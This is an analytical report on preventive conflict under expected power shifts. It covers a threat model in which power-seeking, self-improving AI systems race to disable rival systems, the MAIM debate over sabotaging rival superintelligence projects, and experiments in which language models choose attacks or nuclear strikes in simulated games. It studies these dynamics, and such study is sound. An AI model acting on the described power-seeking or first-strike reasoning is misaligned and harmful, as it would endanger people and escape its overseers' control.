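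If each agent sees a 20% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, both hold back before the upgrade. Once both have the upgrade, an 80% chance that the other will hold back is too low for either to do the same, so both attack and each gets 0.1. The result is the same if only one agent receives the upgrade and the other knows about it. The upgraded agent attacks, and the other expects this and attacks too, rather than accept 0. Even if the first agent could keep its upgrade secret, its expected payoff would rise only from 0.32 to 0.324.

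Talking beforehand may not help much. Even an agent that planned to attack would want its opponent to hold back, because the attacker would then get 0.3 or 0.38 instead of 0.1. The opponent therefore learns little about the agent's plans from a bare promise of restraint.

Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects such fears to matter mainly once a crisis is under way. He doubts that better prospects for a nuclear first strike would lead many leaders to plan one in peacetime, because the risks would be enormous and nobody could test the plan. In a tense crisis or the first days of a war, leaders may no longer expect peace if they don't strike.

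### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model includes time and the option to build a defence, both of which the restraint game lacks. The model comes from a draft paper on whether one very powerful AI system or several will shape the future. It concerns AI systems that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves. The first such system can permanently disable the second unless the second completes a defence in time.

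The model has four parameters, all of them durations:

- *takeoff time*, from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence;
- *lag time*, from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's;
- *attack time*, which a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack;
- *defence time*, which a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

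The leader's attack is ready after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. The leader prevails if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving attack time < lag + defence time. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. The table shows times in days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

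| Lag | Leader's attack is ready | Follower's defence is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Day 30 | Day 25 | Both survive |
| 25 days | Day 30 | Day 35 | The leader disables the follower |

The follower can defend three times as fast as the leader can attack and still lose, because it also has to make up the lag.

Takeoff time cancels out only because it is the same for both systems in the model. If the follower's takeoff lasted six days longer in the first row, its defence would be ready on day 31 and the leader would win. Such a difference could arise because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, the constraints that make a system safe might also slow it down.

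The model also represents relative power only as a head start. An attack succeeds if the target is undefended and fails otherwise, however strong the attacker has become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the shape of a takeoff matters. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the turning point. This acceleration makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would if the chance of victory depended on the two systems' capabilities on the day of the attack. Such dependence seems likely in most conflicts, so the finding that acceleration makes no difference is probably the least robust of the model's results.

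They show how someone could use the model without knowing exact times, by ranking the durations. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. They imagine a person who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence time of about half the attack time. This person might give a probability of 0.70 to the order lag, attack, defence (longest first), 0.20 to lag, defence, attack, and 0.01 to each of the two orders in which defence takes longest. The leader's chance of winning is then at least 0.92, the sum of these probabilities. It could be higher because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest, as it does with the 25-day lag above.

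The 0.92 figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. In another of their examples, the average times are 15 days for the lag, 30 for an attack and 3 for a defence, and the leader's chance falls to about 0.3%.

Attacks may be quicker than defences, at least in hacking. If a system has 100 security flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the attacker's flaw is almost certainly one that the defender missed. Even if each finds 90, the attacker very probably has a way in. The defender is safe only when it has found nearly all the flaws, so defence may gain the advantage once both sides invest heavily.

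### Does the leader have to attack?

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. In a later version, it decides whether to attack by weighing victory, a failed attack and leaving the follower alone. If these are worth 100, 0 and 60 to the leader, it attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack were worth 50 instead of 0, it would attack at any chance above 20%. If a failed attack were worth 0 and peace were worth 95, a leader that was 92% sure of victory would not attack.

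Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than coexistence, because a surviving follower could obstruct the leader's plans or overtake it. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This depends on the systems' goals, since a leader that gains a lot from trading with the follower, or gains little more from controlling everything, may value victory less.

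In this model, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead becomes more cautious, because its attack is less likely to succeed and it may need a defence against a system that started earlier. Having more competitors also makes a system more cautious, because it would have to defeat them all to be the sole survivor. In the restraint game, doubt about the other agent encourages attack instead. The effects differ because systems in this model have the option to defend, while an agent in the restraint game can protect itself only by attacking.

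The model also assumes that the two systems cannot make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with the commitment problem, since the leader could accept any concessions and attack anyway. They allow that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. But their advice on how much the systems should know about each other depends heavily on the assumption. If the systems can't bargain, hiding each one's capabilities from the other makes the leader less sure of winning and therefore less likely to attack. If they can, secrecy makes it harder to agree on their odds of winning, and therefore on how to divide what is at stake. Goldstein's own model of AI systems and humanity allows bargaining, so he recommends better measurement of AI capabilities.

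### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

States might intervene long before AI systems could fight each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country seemed close to *superintelligence* (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain), its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They argue that this threat could deter the attempt, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

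Sole control of superintelligence might give a state the decisive strategic advantage that Patell and Guest discuss, perhaps even over nuclear-armed rivals. Those rivals couldn't rely on promises of restraint, but they could disrupt the work. The largest AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, laboratories with weak security, and a fragile supply of advanced chips. A rival could start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this has less reason to seek dominance.

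Under MAIM, states threaten to destroy a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, such sabotage is preventive, because the saboteur need not expect an imminent attack.

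*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' facilities. To make the situation more stable, it proposes that governments build data centres away from cities, explain in advance how they might escalate, and work towards inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

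Detecting a rival's progress is one weak point. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the easiest things to count (chips, data centres and computing power) are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A state could miss a breakthrough of that kind, or see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

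False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence services would detect this 90% of the time but would raise the alarm in 10% of harmless cases. Only about a third of alarms would be correct. Arnold also describes a spiral much like Schelling's, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack a project that looks nearly finished.

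Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections, AI systems take months or years, not days, to get from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), governments could also deliberately increase visibility, along with their capacity for sabotage, until each side had enough of both.

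The reply is fair about the race itself. But MAIM also discourages states from protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Leaving a project exposed in this way is meant to preserve deterrence, but it also leaves the project open to an attack made in error.

Critics also ask what would trigger sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis examines the suggested red line of fully automated AI research. He thinks this line comes too late, because a state that reaches it may already be close to a decisive advantage. AI already helps researchers and its share of the work grows gradually, so a state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. The proposal is also circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain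 inspections, but without inspections they may be unable to tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. Early, limited sabotage could also show where a government's limits lie. This answers the complaint about precision better than the one about timing, because ambiguity may make a rival cautious but doesn't help a government recognise when it has to act. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where outsiders have more to observe. That would delay some of AI's benefits.

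Even well-timed sabotage might not deter a rival. Abecassis argues that it would usually delay a project without stopping it, since developers can return to a saved copy of a model. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the two sides constantly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going.

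Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. For example, if a project costs 10 and success would bring 100, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. A saboteur with a lower success rate would have to threaten something else the rival values, which would increase the danger of a wider war.

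Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would slow a state determined to race at any cost by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and that the state's defiance would make its intentions plain. They don't claim that MAIM would stop such a state. By the time its intentions were plain, its rivals would face a better-protected project and have less time left.

Escalation could also begin with a misunderstanding. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't know about it. A government that had never heard of the doctrine might treat the sabotage of a data centre as an ordinary act of war. The paper also predicts that any such regime would be temporary, since better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a project needs. It does not conclude that racing is safer, because an unrestrained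 race also raises the risk of escalation.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, was among the early critiques. Delaney later reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and estimated probabilities, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

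Delaney acknowledges that the steps are not fully independent, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. The estimate is one person's judgement, but it helps show where people disagree. Someone who rejects MAIM because they think superintelligence would not overcome nuclear weapons disputes the first number, while someone who thinks Washington would fight back disputes the last.

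### What weakens the reasons to attack

*Protected retaliation* makes a surprise attack less rewarding. Suppose that, in the restraint game after the upgrade, the victim can still hit back hard enough to cut the attacker's payoff from 0.38 to 0.2. The belief needed for restraint then falls from 83% to 33%. A company's agent might get similar protection from a backup copy in another location or from an owner who can afford to sue.

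A protected ability to retaliate also limits how much a declining side can lose, which weakens its preventive motive. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, using thousands of components that it could never test together. If only 1,000 independent steps had to succeed and each was 99.9% reliable, the whole operation would have about a 37% chance of success.

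Fearon's argument also weakens the case for MAIM, since a state that keeps its deterrent has less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. But leaders act on what they believe about AGI, as Mueller stresses, and some may believe the more dramatic forecasts. Retaliation also works poorly against small or secret attacks, because a government can't punish a saboteur it can't identify, and few would believe a threat to answer a minor cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

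*Early warning* helps because an agent that sees an attack coming can respond in time. Suppose warning works half the time, and a detected attack leaves both sides with 0.1, as if they had attacked together. Then even with the upgraded surprise attack, an agent needs to be only about 24% confident that its opponent will hold back for restraint to make sense. But the warning system has to be accurate, because if an agent responds to false alarms by attacking, its opponent has another reason to expect an attack.

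*Slow upgrades* reduce the preventive motive, as in the bargaining example. It is less clear whether a slower race between states would be safer, and two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when governments are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument relies on transparency as well as speed, but intense competition gives governments and companies a reason to conceal their progress.

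Announcing an upgrade removes the fear of an unknown advance, but it also lets a declining agent know how long it has left to attack. An announcement is therefore more reassuring when the upgrade is small, or when the other side will soon receive it too.

*Resilience* has attracted more attention in the recent debate about states. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry robust enough to withstand attacks, so that rivals gain less from attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals conflict with the idea of keeping AI projects vulnerable so that rivals feel safe. Protection makes sense if the main danger is a mistaken or opportunistic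 attack, but vulnerability makes more sense if the main danger is the leader using its advantage to dominate everyone else. Mueller's chapter recognises that a state can't maximise both, but some measures, such as better tools for identifying attackers, fit either approach.

*Defences that spread quickly* shorten the period in which a leader can exploit its advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense example with a 25-day lag, if the defence time fell from 10 days to 4, the follower's defence would be ready on day 29, one day before the attack. A leader, or the company that built it, could help by sharing fixes for the flaws it discovers. But if the lag is longer than the attack time, no defence that begins after takeoff can be quick enough, so the follower's developers would have to build it in beforehand.

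Restricting both systems' resources can have the same effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The leader narrowly wins, because its attack is ready at 100 and the defence at 101. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126. They also suggest that differences between systems would protect them, since an attacker would have to prepare a separate attack on each. These differences could also slow the spread of defences, because a fix for one design may not work on another.

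## Controlled experiments with people and language models

Bargaining theory predicts when a declining side will fight, but the prediction is hard to test against history because strength, stakes, information and leaders all change together, and nobody can rerun a crisis with different odds. In an experiment, a researcher can fix the odds of winning, announce how they will change, and count how often the declining side attacks. Economists and political scientists have done this with students playing for money. More recent experiments put language models in simulated conflicts, although the games differ in what can change.

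### People who know they are about to weaken

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) turned the theory into a two-stage game for students in Nanjing. In each stage, a rising player proposes how to split 10 tokens with a declining player, who either accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes all 20 tokens from both stages, regardless of any earlier agreement, and each side pays 5. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it can't be acting out of fear that the other will attack first.

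By fighting at once, the declining player gains an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to hand over anything in the second. If both players care only about their expected winnings, they should fight every time. In another version, the declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning. Fighting then gains it an average of 9 tokens, so a first offer of 9 should prevent a fight.

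Eighty people played each version for 20 rounds, with changing partners. Declining players fought in the first stage 56.6% of the time when they started with an 80% chance of winning, and 41.0% when they started with a 70% chance. The theory predicts 100% and 0%, so the difference was in the predicted direction but much smaller.

Low offers explain some of the unexpected fighting. When the declining player's chance started at 70%, about half of the first offers were below the 9 tokens needed to keep the peace. But even when the rising player offered all 10, declining players fought a quarter of the time. Others unexpectedly kept the peace. With a starting chance of 80%, just over half of the declining players who were offered 10 tokens took them, although a fight was worth 11 on average. The fight carried a one-in-five chance of losing 5 tokens, and many people dislike such risks. Ten tokens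 was also half of the total, which may have looked fair.

The two versions differ in the declining player's initial strength as well as in the size of the power shift, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the shift's size. A player who ignored the second stage would still find fighting more attractive at 80% than at 70%.

A test of binding promises avoided this problem. The odds were again 80% and then 30%, but the computer held the rising player to the second-stage offer that player had announced at the start. Early fights fell from 56.6% to 44.3%. When the binding offers totaled at least 11 tokens, which should have been enough, declining players fought 31.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% when the offers fell short. Rising players offered too little in 42.2% of cases, so much of the remaining conflict came from low offers rather than an inability to commit.

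Nonbinding announcements had no detectable effect on the decision to fight. Declining players were right to ignore them, since rising players who reached the second stage without a binding promise then offered an average of 0.47 tokens.

Abbink and colleagues also found that early fights were less common when the same two people stayed together throughout, and when players could exchange free-form messages for two minutes before each round. Perhaps people take a promise more seriously when it is in their partner's own words than when it is a number on a screen.

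Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated early fights when the rising player made the highest possible first offer. In the earlier three-round example, a higher cost made little difference because it also reduced what the rising agent had to leave its partner later. In this game, the rising player leaves its partner almost nothing later anyway, so a higher cost mainly makes an early fight less attractive.

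*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) separated the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information, the other standard explanation of why rational parties fight. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. This supports Fearon's account of foreseen shifts, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that private information has no effect.

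### When a longer future makes people fight more

People who expect to meet again usually have more reason to cooperate, but an expected shift in power can reverse this. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this with 72 students. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth 1. The other could accept the offer or trigger a lottery, which cost each player 0.2 and gave the winner control of the prize in that period and every later one. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance afterwards. After each period, the game had a 70% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 30% chance for the other half.

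When the game has a 70% chance of continuing, an immediate fight is worth about 2.13 to the declining player. If it accepts the entire first prize and then the worst terms it would tolerate, it can expect only 1.56, so no first offer is large enough to prevent a fight. With a 30% chance of continuing, a fight is worth 0.80, and an offer of 0.73 should prevent it. The shift in power is the same in both cases, but in the shorter game the players will probably never reach the period when it matters.

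The students played two full sets of games. In the second set, those in the longer game rejected 63% of first offers, compared with 51% in the shorter one. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (*p* = 0.08 in a one-sided test). It is much stronger for offers of at least 0.7, of which students rejected 61% in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one. Generous offers allow a fairer comparison, because a declining player should reject a stingy offer in either game.

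| Experiment | Condition | Theory predicts an early fight | Early fights observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and colleagues | 80% chance, then 30% | Always | 56.6% |
| | 70% chance, then 30% | Never, after a sufficient offer | 41.0% |
| | 80% chance, then 30%, with binding offers | Never, after a sufficient offer | 44.3% |
| Tingley | 70% chance of continuing | Always | 63% |
| | 30% chance of continuing | Never, after a sufficient offer | 51% |

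People in both experiments fought too rarely when the theory predicted certain conflict and too often when it predicted peace. Their choices moved somewhat closer to the theory as they gained experience. In Tingley's first set of games, the overall rejection rates were nearly equal, at 54% and 55%, and they diverged only in the second set. Another group of students played the longer game either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the estimate's uncertainty range was from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

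McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, also found that subjects chose destructive conflict more often as the future became more important. In their setting, rivals can't make agreements about arms, and open conflict leaves them in very different positions from a settlement. Fighting therefore changes their future relative power, whereas Tingley's declining player fights to prevent a change that is already coming.

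Expectations about wealth may work in a similar way. In a rivalry game by Villeval and co-authors, players either kept the status quo or challenged a rival while economic prospects declined, stayed constant or improved. They fought most when prospects declined and least when prospects improved. Villeval and co-authors explain this partly by psychological costs and reciprocity, which the standard bargaining model does not include.

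### Language models in a game of attack and restraint

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking an agent that did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. In the basic version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods. Other versions added a third agent, told the agents the game would last exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages.

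The table shows how many games ended in an attack. Each model played 20 games in each version.

| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The version with a known end is the most useful for studying foreseen change, because it shows that information about a distant event was enough to immediately change what the models did. All the games had a limit of ten periods, and the only difference was that the agents now knew it. Of the 80 games, 60 ended in the first period. Even Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version, attacked in every game. Some models wrote down reasoning that follows a standard argument. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation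 left to protect, so both agents should attack. Since they expect that, they have nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first.

But the event was the end of the game, not a power shift. The ranking of outcomes was the same for every agent and never changed, so no agent was rising or declining. Chupilkin lists shifting power as an extension for later work.

The game also can't show why an agent attacks. In the restraint game from the previous section, each agent preferred mutual restraint to a successful surprise attack, so only distrust gave it a reason to strike. In Chupilkin's game, an agent does better in any single period by attacking, whatever the other does, so an attack could reflect fear or simply a wish for the best outcome. GPT-5 gave both reasons in a game with three agents, saying that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others held back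 and avoid its worst if they didn't.

Some of the increase with three agents would have occurred even if no agent had become more aggressive, because another agent adds another chance of an attack. If each agent had attacked independently and as often as its model did in the basic version, the share of games ending in an attack would have risen from 65% to about 71%. It actually rose to 81.3%, and most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which went from no attacks to attacking in 30% of games.

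Fewer games ended in an attack when agents could send messages, but nearly all of this improvement came before any agent had read one. Agents chose at the same time and could read each other's messages only in later periods. Without messages, 52 games ended in an attack, 51 of them in the first period. With messages, 34 did, 33 of them in the first period. This complicates Chupilkin's argument that messages helped agents to build shared expectations, make informal rules and reassure each other, as when one GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce an attack one period in advance.

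Telling the models they would be able to communicate seems to have been enough to make some of them refrain from attacking. Games that were peaceful in the first period nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. The messages may have reflected how the models understood the game, but this experiment offers little evidence that their content prevented attacks.

### Rising and declining powers in simulated crises

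*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to simulating a power shift. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, and a game ended when one side had gained enough territory or time ran out.

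Two of the seven scenarios described a power transition between a rising challenger and a declining leader. In the prompt, the challenger was told that this was its "moment to challenge the established order", and the leader was warned that looking weak would speed up its decline. In every one of these games, Payne found both preventive reasoning and the argument that an opportunity was about to pass.

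This result deserves little weight for several reasons. The models' explanations refer to an instruction that the opportunity "may not come again". A model that repeats this has understood its prompt but hasn't worked out for itself that waiting would be harmful. There were also at most six power-transition games. All of them were among the nine games, out of 21, that had no deadline, and at least three of those nine used another scenario. And a count of games doesn't show how often a model reasoned that waiting would be harmful or whether the reasoning changed its decision.

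The rise and decline existed only in the prompt's story. State Alpha always started with 1,944 nuclear warheads and a conventional strength of 85 out of 100, and State Beta with 347 warheads and a strength of 95, whichever state the prompt described as rising. Fighting wore down both sides' forces during a game, but no rule made the rising state stronger over time, so a model that waited for its promised rise would not have gained strength.

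The models also didn't behave quite as the bargaining theory predicts, because the rising side was eager to act early too. Claude, playing the rising state, called the first turn its decisive moment and argued for bold action despite its weaker conventional forces. This reasoning fits the different theory Payne was testing, in which rising powers take risks to challenge the established order. But the prompt could also explain it, and the experiment's design can't separate the two explanations.

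GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to its actions. In games without a deadline, it often recognised that its position was getting worse, yet it kept choosing restraint, and it lost every power-transition game it played. With a deadline, its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. It won none of its four decisive games without a deadline and six of eight with one.

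In one of the deadline games, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would win them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won. Unlike the rise and decline, this deadline was a real part of the rules. It made a loss certain unless the model acted, which resembles the position of a declining agent just before its rival's update. But a deadline applies to both sides and doesn't make either stronger. Some deadline scenarios also included the threat that defeat would destroy the model's government, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

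The timing in Payne's games differed from that in Chupilkin's, where a known end mostly led to attacks in the first period. Six of Payne's 12 deadline games ended well before the deadline, and the other six ended within two turns of it. If agents' responses to an announced update varied in the same way, someone monitoring them would need to watch both the day of the announcement and the day before the update.

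One scenario tested the motive to strike first by telling each leader that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude, given the same warning in a game against Gemini, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its information about the enemy was only moderately reliable, and acting on it might provoke the attack described in the warning. Claude eventually won that game.

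None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no deal benefiting both sides for a concession to protect. The lack of concessions would be worrying in the situations bargaining theory describes, where a rising side can often secure peace with a generous early offer. The result is better evidence of how models play a contest of escalation than of whether they would compromise in a negotiation.

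### Where people and models differ

Tingley's students fought more when the game was likely to continue, while Chupilkin's models attacked less when they didn't know when theirs would end. Differences between the games explain these seemingly opposite effects of length better than differences between people and models, since only the students faced a power shift. Models might well behave as the students did if they played Tingley's game, and the students might cooperate more in a long version of Chupilkin's.

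The average result from eighty students describes a population, whereas twenty games with Sonnet show only how one model behaves. The 65% rate in Chupilkin's basic version is an average of four very different models, and without Sonnet it would have been 86.7%. A company that wants to know whether its agents will attack therefore needs results for the particular model it uses. Thousands of agents that run on the same model may also all attack in the same circumstances, which is a risk that a group of people would not pose.

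People sometimes sacrificed money to punish an unfair offer. In the version where declining players had started with an 80% chance, those players fought in 11.0% of the second stages they reached, almost always after offers that totalled less than half of the tokens. A fight at that point was worth 1 token on average, less than any of the offers. A rising player that makes the smallest offer acceptable in theory therefore risks a fight with a human partner. Neither experiment with models measured this, because their agents could not make offers for each other to accept or refuse.

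The stakes also differed, because students earned real money, at least in the main experiments, while the models received a description of outcomes that had no consequences for them. A model may treat such a game as a puzzle with a textbook answer. Gemini, for instance, wrote that it would use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last period to the first. It might act differently as a purchasing agent managing a customer's account. Chupilkin warns against assuming that the models' written reasoning shows how they think, and describes it as text that they generated under experimental instructions.

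Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures for particular models are dated. Chupilkin identifies two of the models only as "Sonnet" and "Gemini", which may prevent other researchers from repeating those games exactly. A more lasting finding is that small changes in a prompt, such as a known end or a deadline, could make a restrained model aggressive. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that was restrained in one test will be restrained in another.

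### How an experiment could test a foreseen upgrade

Other experiments have measured how a stronger model affects a bargain, but with the models' strengths fixed. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, giving the buyer the stronger of two related models raised its share of the surplus by 2.7 percentage points. If a buyer's owner announced that it would make this upgrade before the next contract, the seller could expect to lose 2.7 points. If the seller refused to deal with the buyer again, it would lose its entire share, about 62%. An expected upgrade of that size therefore gives the seller little reason to break off relations, though it might ask for a longer contract on current terms.

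An experiment could combine these negotiations with the two-stage design that Abbink and colleagues used. A buyer and a seller would agree on two contracts, one after the other. In some runs, a more capable model would replace the buyer's model between the contracts. The researcher would also vary what the seller is told before the first contract.

| | The upgrade takes place | No upgrade takes place |
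|---|---|---|
| The seller expects an upgrade | Foresight and a real change | Foresight alone |
| The seller expects no upgrade | A surprise | Neither |

The first contract would show the effect of expecting an upgrade. If sellers who expected one drove harder bargains or walked away more often than those who didn't, the expectation would have to be the cause, because no buyer would have changed yet. The second contract would show how much the upgrade itself was worth. To test whether promises help, the researcher could add runs in which the buyer's first model fixes the terms of the second contract and its replacement can't alter them.

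The prompt would need careful wording after Payne's experience. It should state that the buyer's model will change and let the seller work out what that implies, with no hint that an opportunity is about to pass. The seller would also need something useful to do early, such as demanding a long contract or paying a fee to switch to another buyer, because otherwise it couldn't act on the upgrade even if it foresaw it perfectly.

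## Field evidence from states, pricing software and AI releases

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't set the odds or announce changes in strength, but three bodies of evidence each contain part of the pattern. Governments have gone to war when they expected to grow weaker. German petrol stations have adopted pricing software at different times from their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed who could use some of the most capable AI models.

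### States that expected to lose ground

The political scientist Jack Levy sums up the reasoning behind preventive war as "better now than later", and notes that historians have found it in many decisions to go to war. Their accounts are suggestive, but a government that wants war for other reasons can justify it with the same argument.

Statistical tests face a different difficulty, because the theory is about the shift in power that leaders expect, while data on armies and economies record the strength that states turned out to have. If a preventive war succeeds, the rival's rise never happens, and a researcher who looks at later strength finds no shift. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, dealt with this by building a statistical model of states' future power. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises,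 another state becomes more likely to start a war against it now, as the theory of preventive war predicts. The forecast is still a researcher's estimate, and leaders at the time may have been more or less worried than it would justify.

Expected shifts in power may matter even when they are unlikely. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds in a theoretical model that the most dangerous shifts are improbable but extreme, so some wars would be reactions to a rise in power that would probably never have happened. The paper's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, supports a different result, that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts.

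The three-round bargaining example suggests one reason borrowing costs could matter. The rising agent would do better to borrow the extra 20 it needed to keep the peace than to fight, but only if it repaid less than 40.

Attacks on nuclear programmes give a narrower test, because a first nuclear weapon is a large shift in power that other states can often foresee. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks are rare. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

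An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state seeking the weapon was highly autocratic, or if the two had opposed foreign policies. The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A positive estimate means that past violence raises the likelihood. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't rule out other explanations for the result.

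These results don't fit well with the simplest account of preventive war, in which, as Levy describes it, power is the main issue and particular quarrels are secondary. A nuclear programme alarmed old enemies much more than it alarmed other states, although a bomb is equally powerful against both. Perhaps a declining state considers what the rising one would do with its strength as well as how much it will have. In the bargaining models, the rising side always uses new strength to demand more, so they can't represent differences in how states would use it.

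Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This is a reason not to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter preventive attacks, but a limited one, because these attacks were meant to hit the target before it had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Two contested cases

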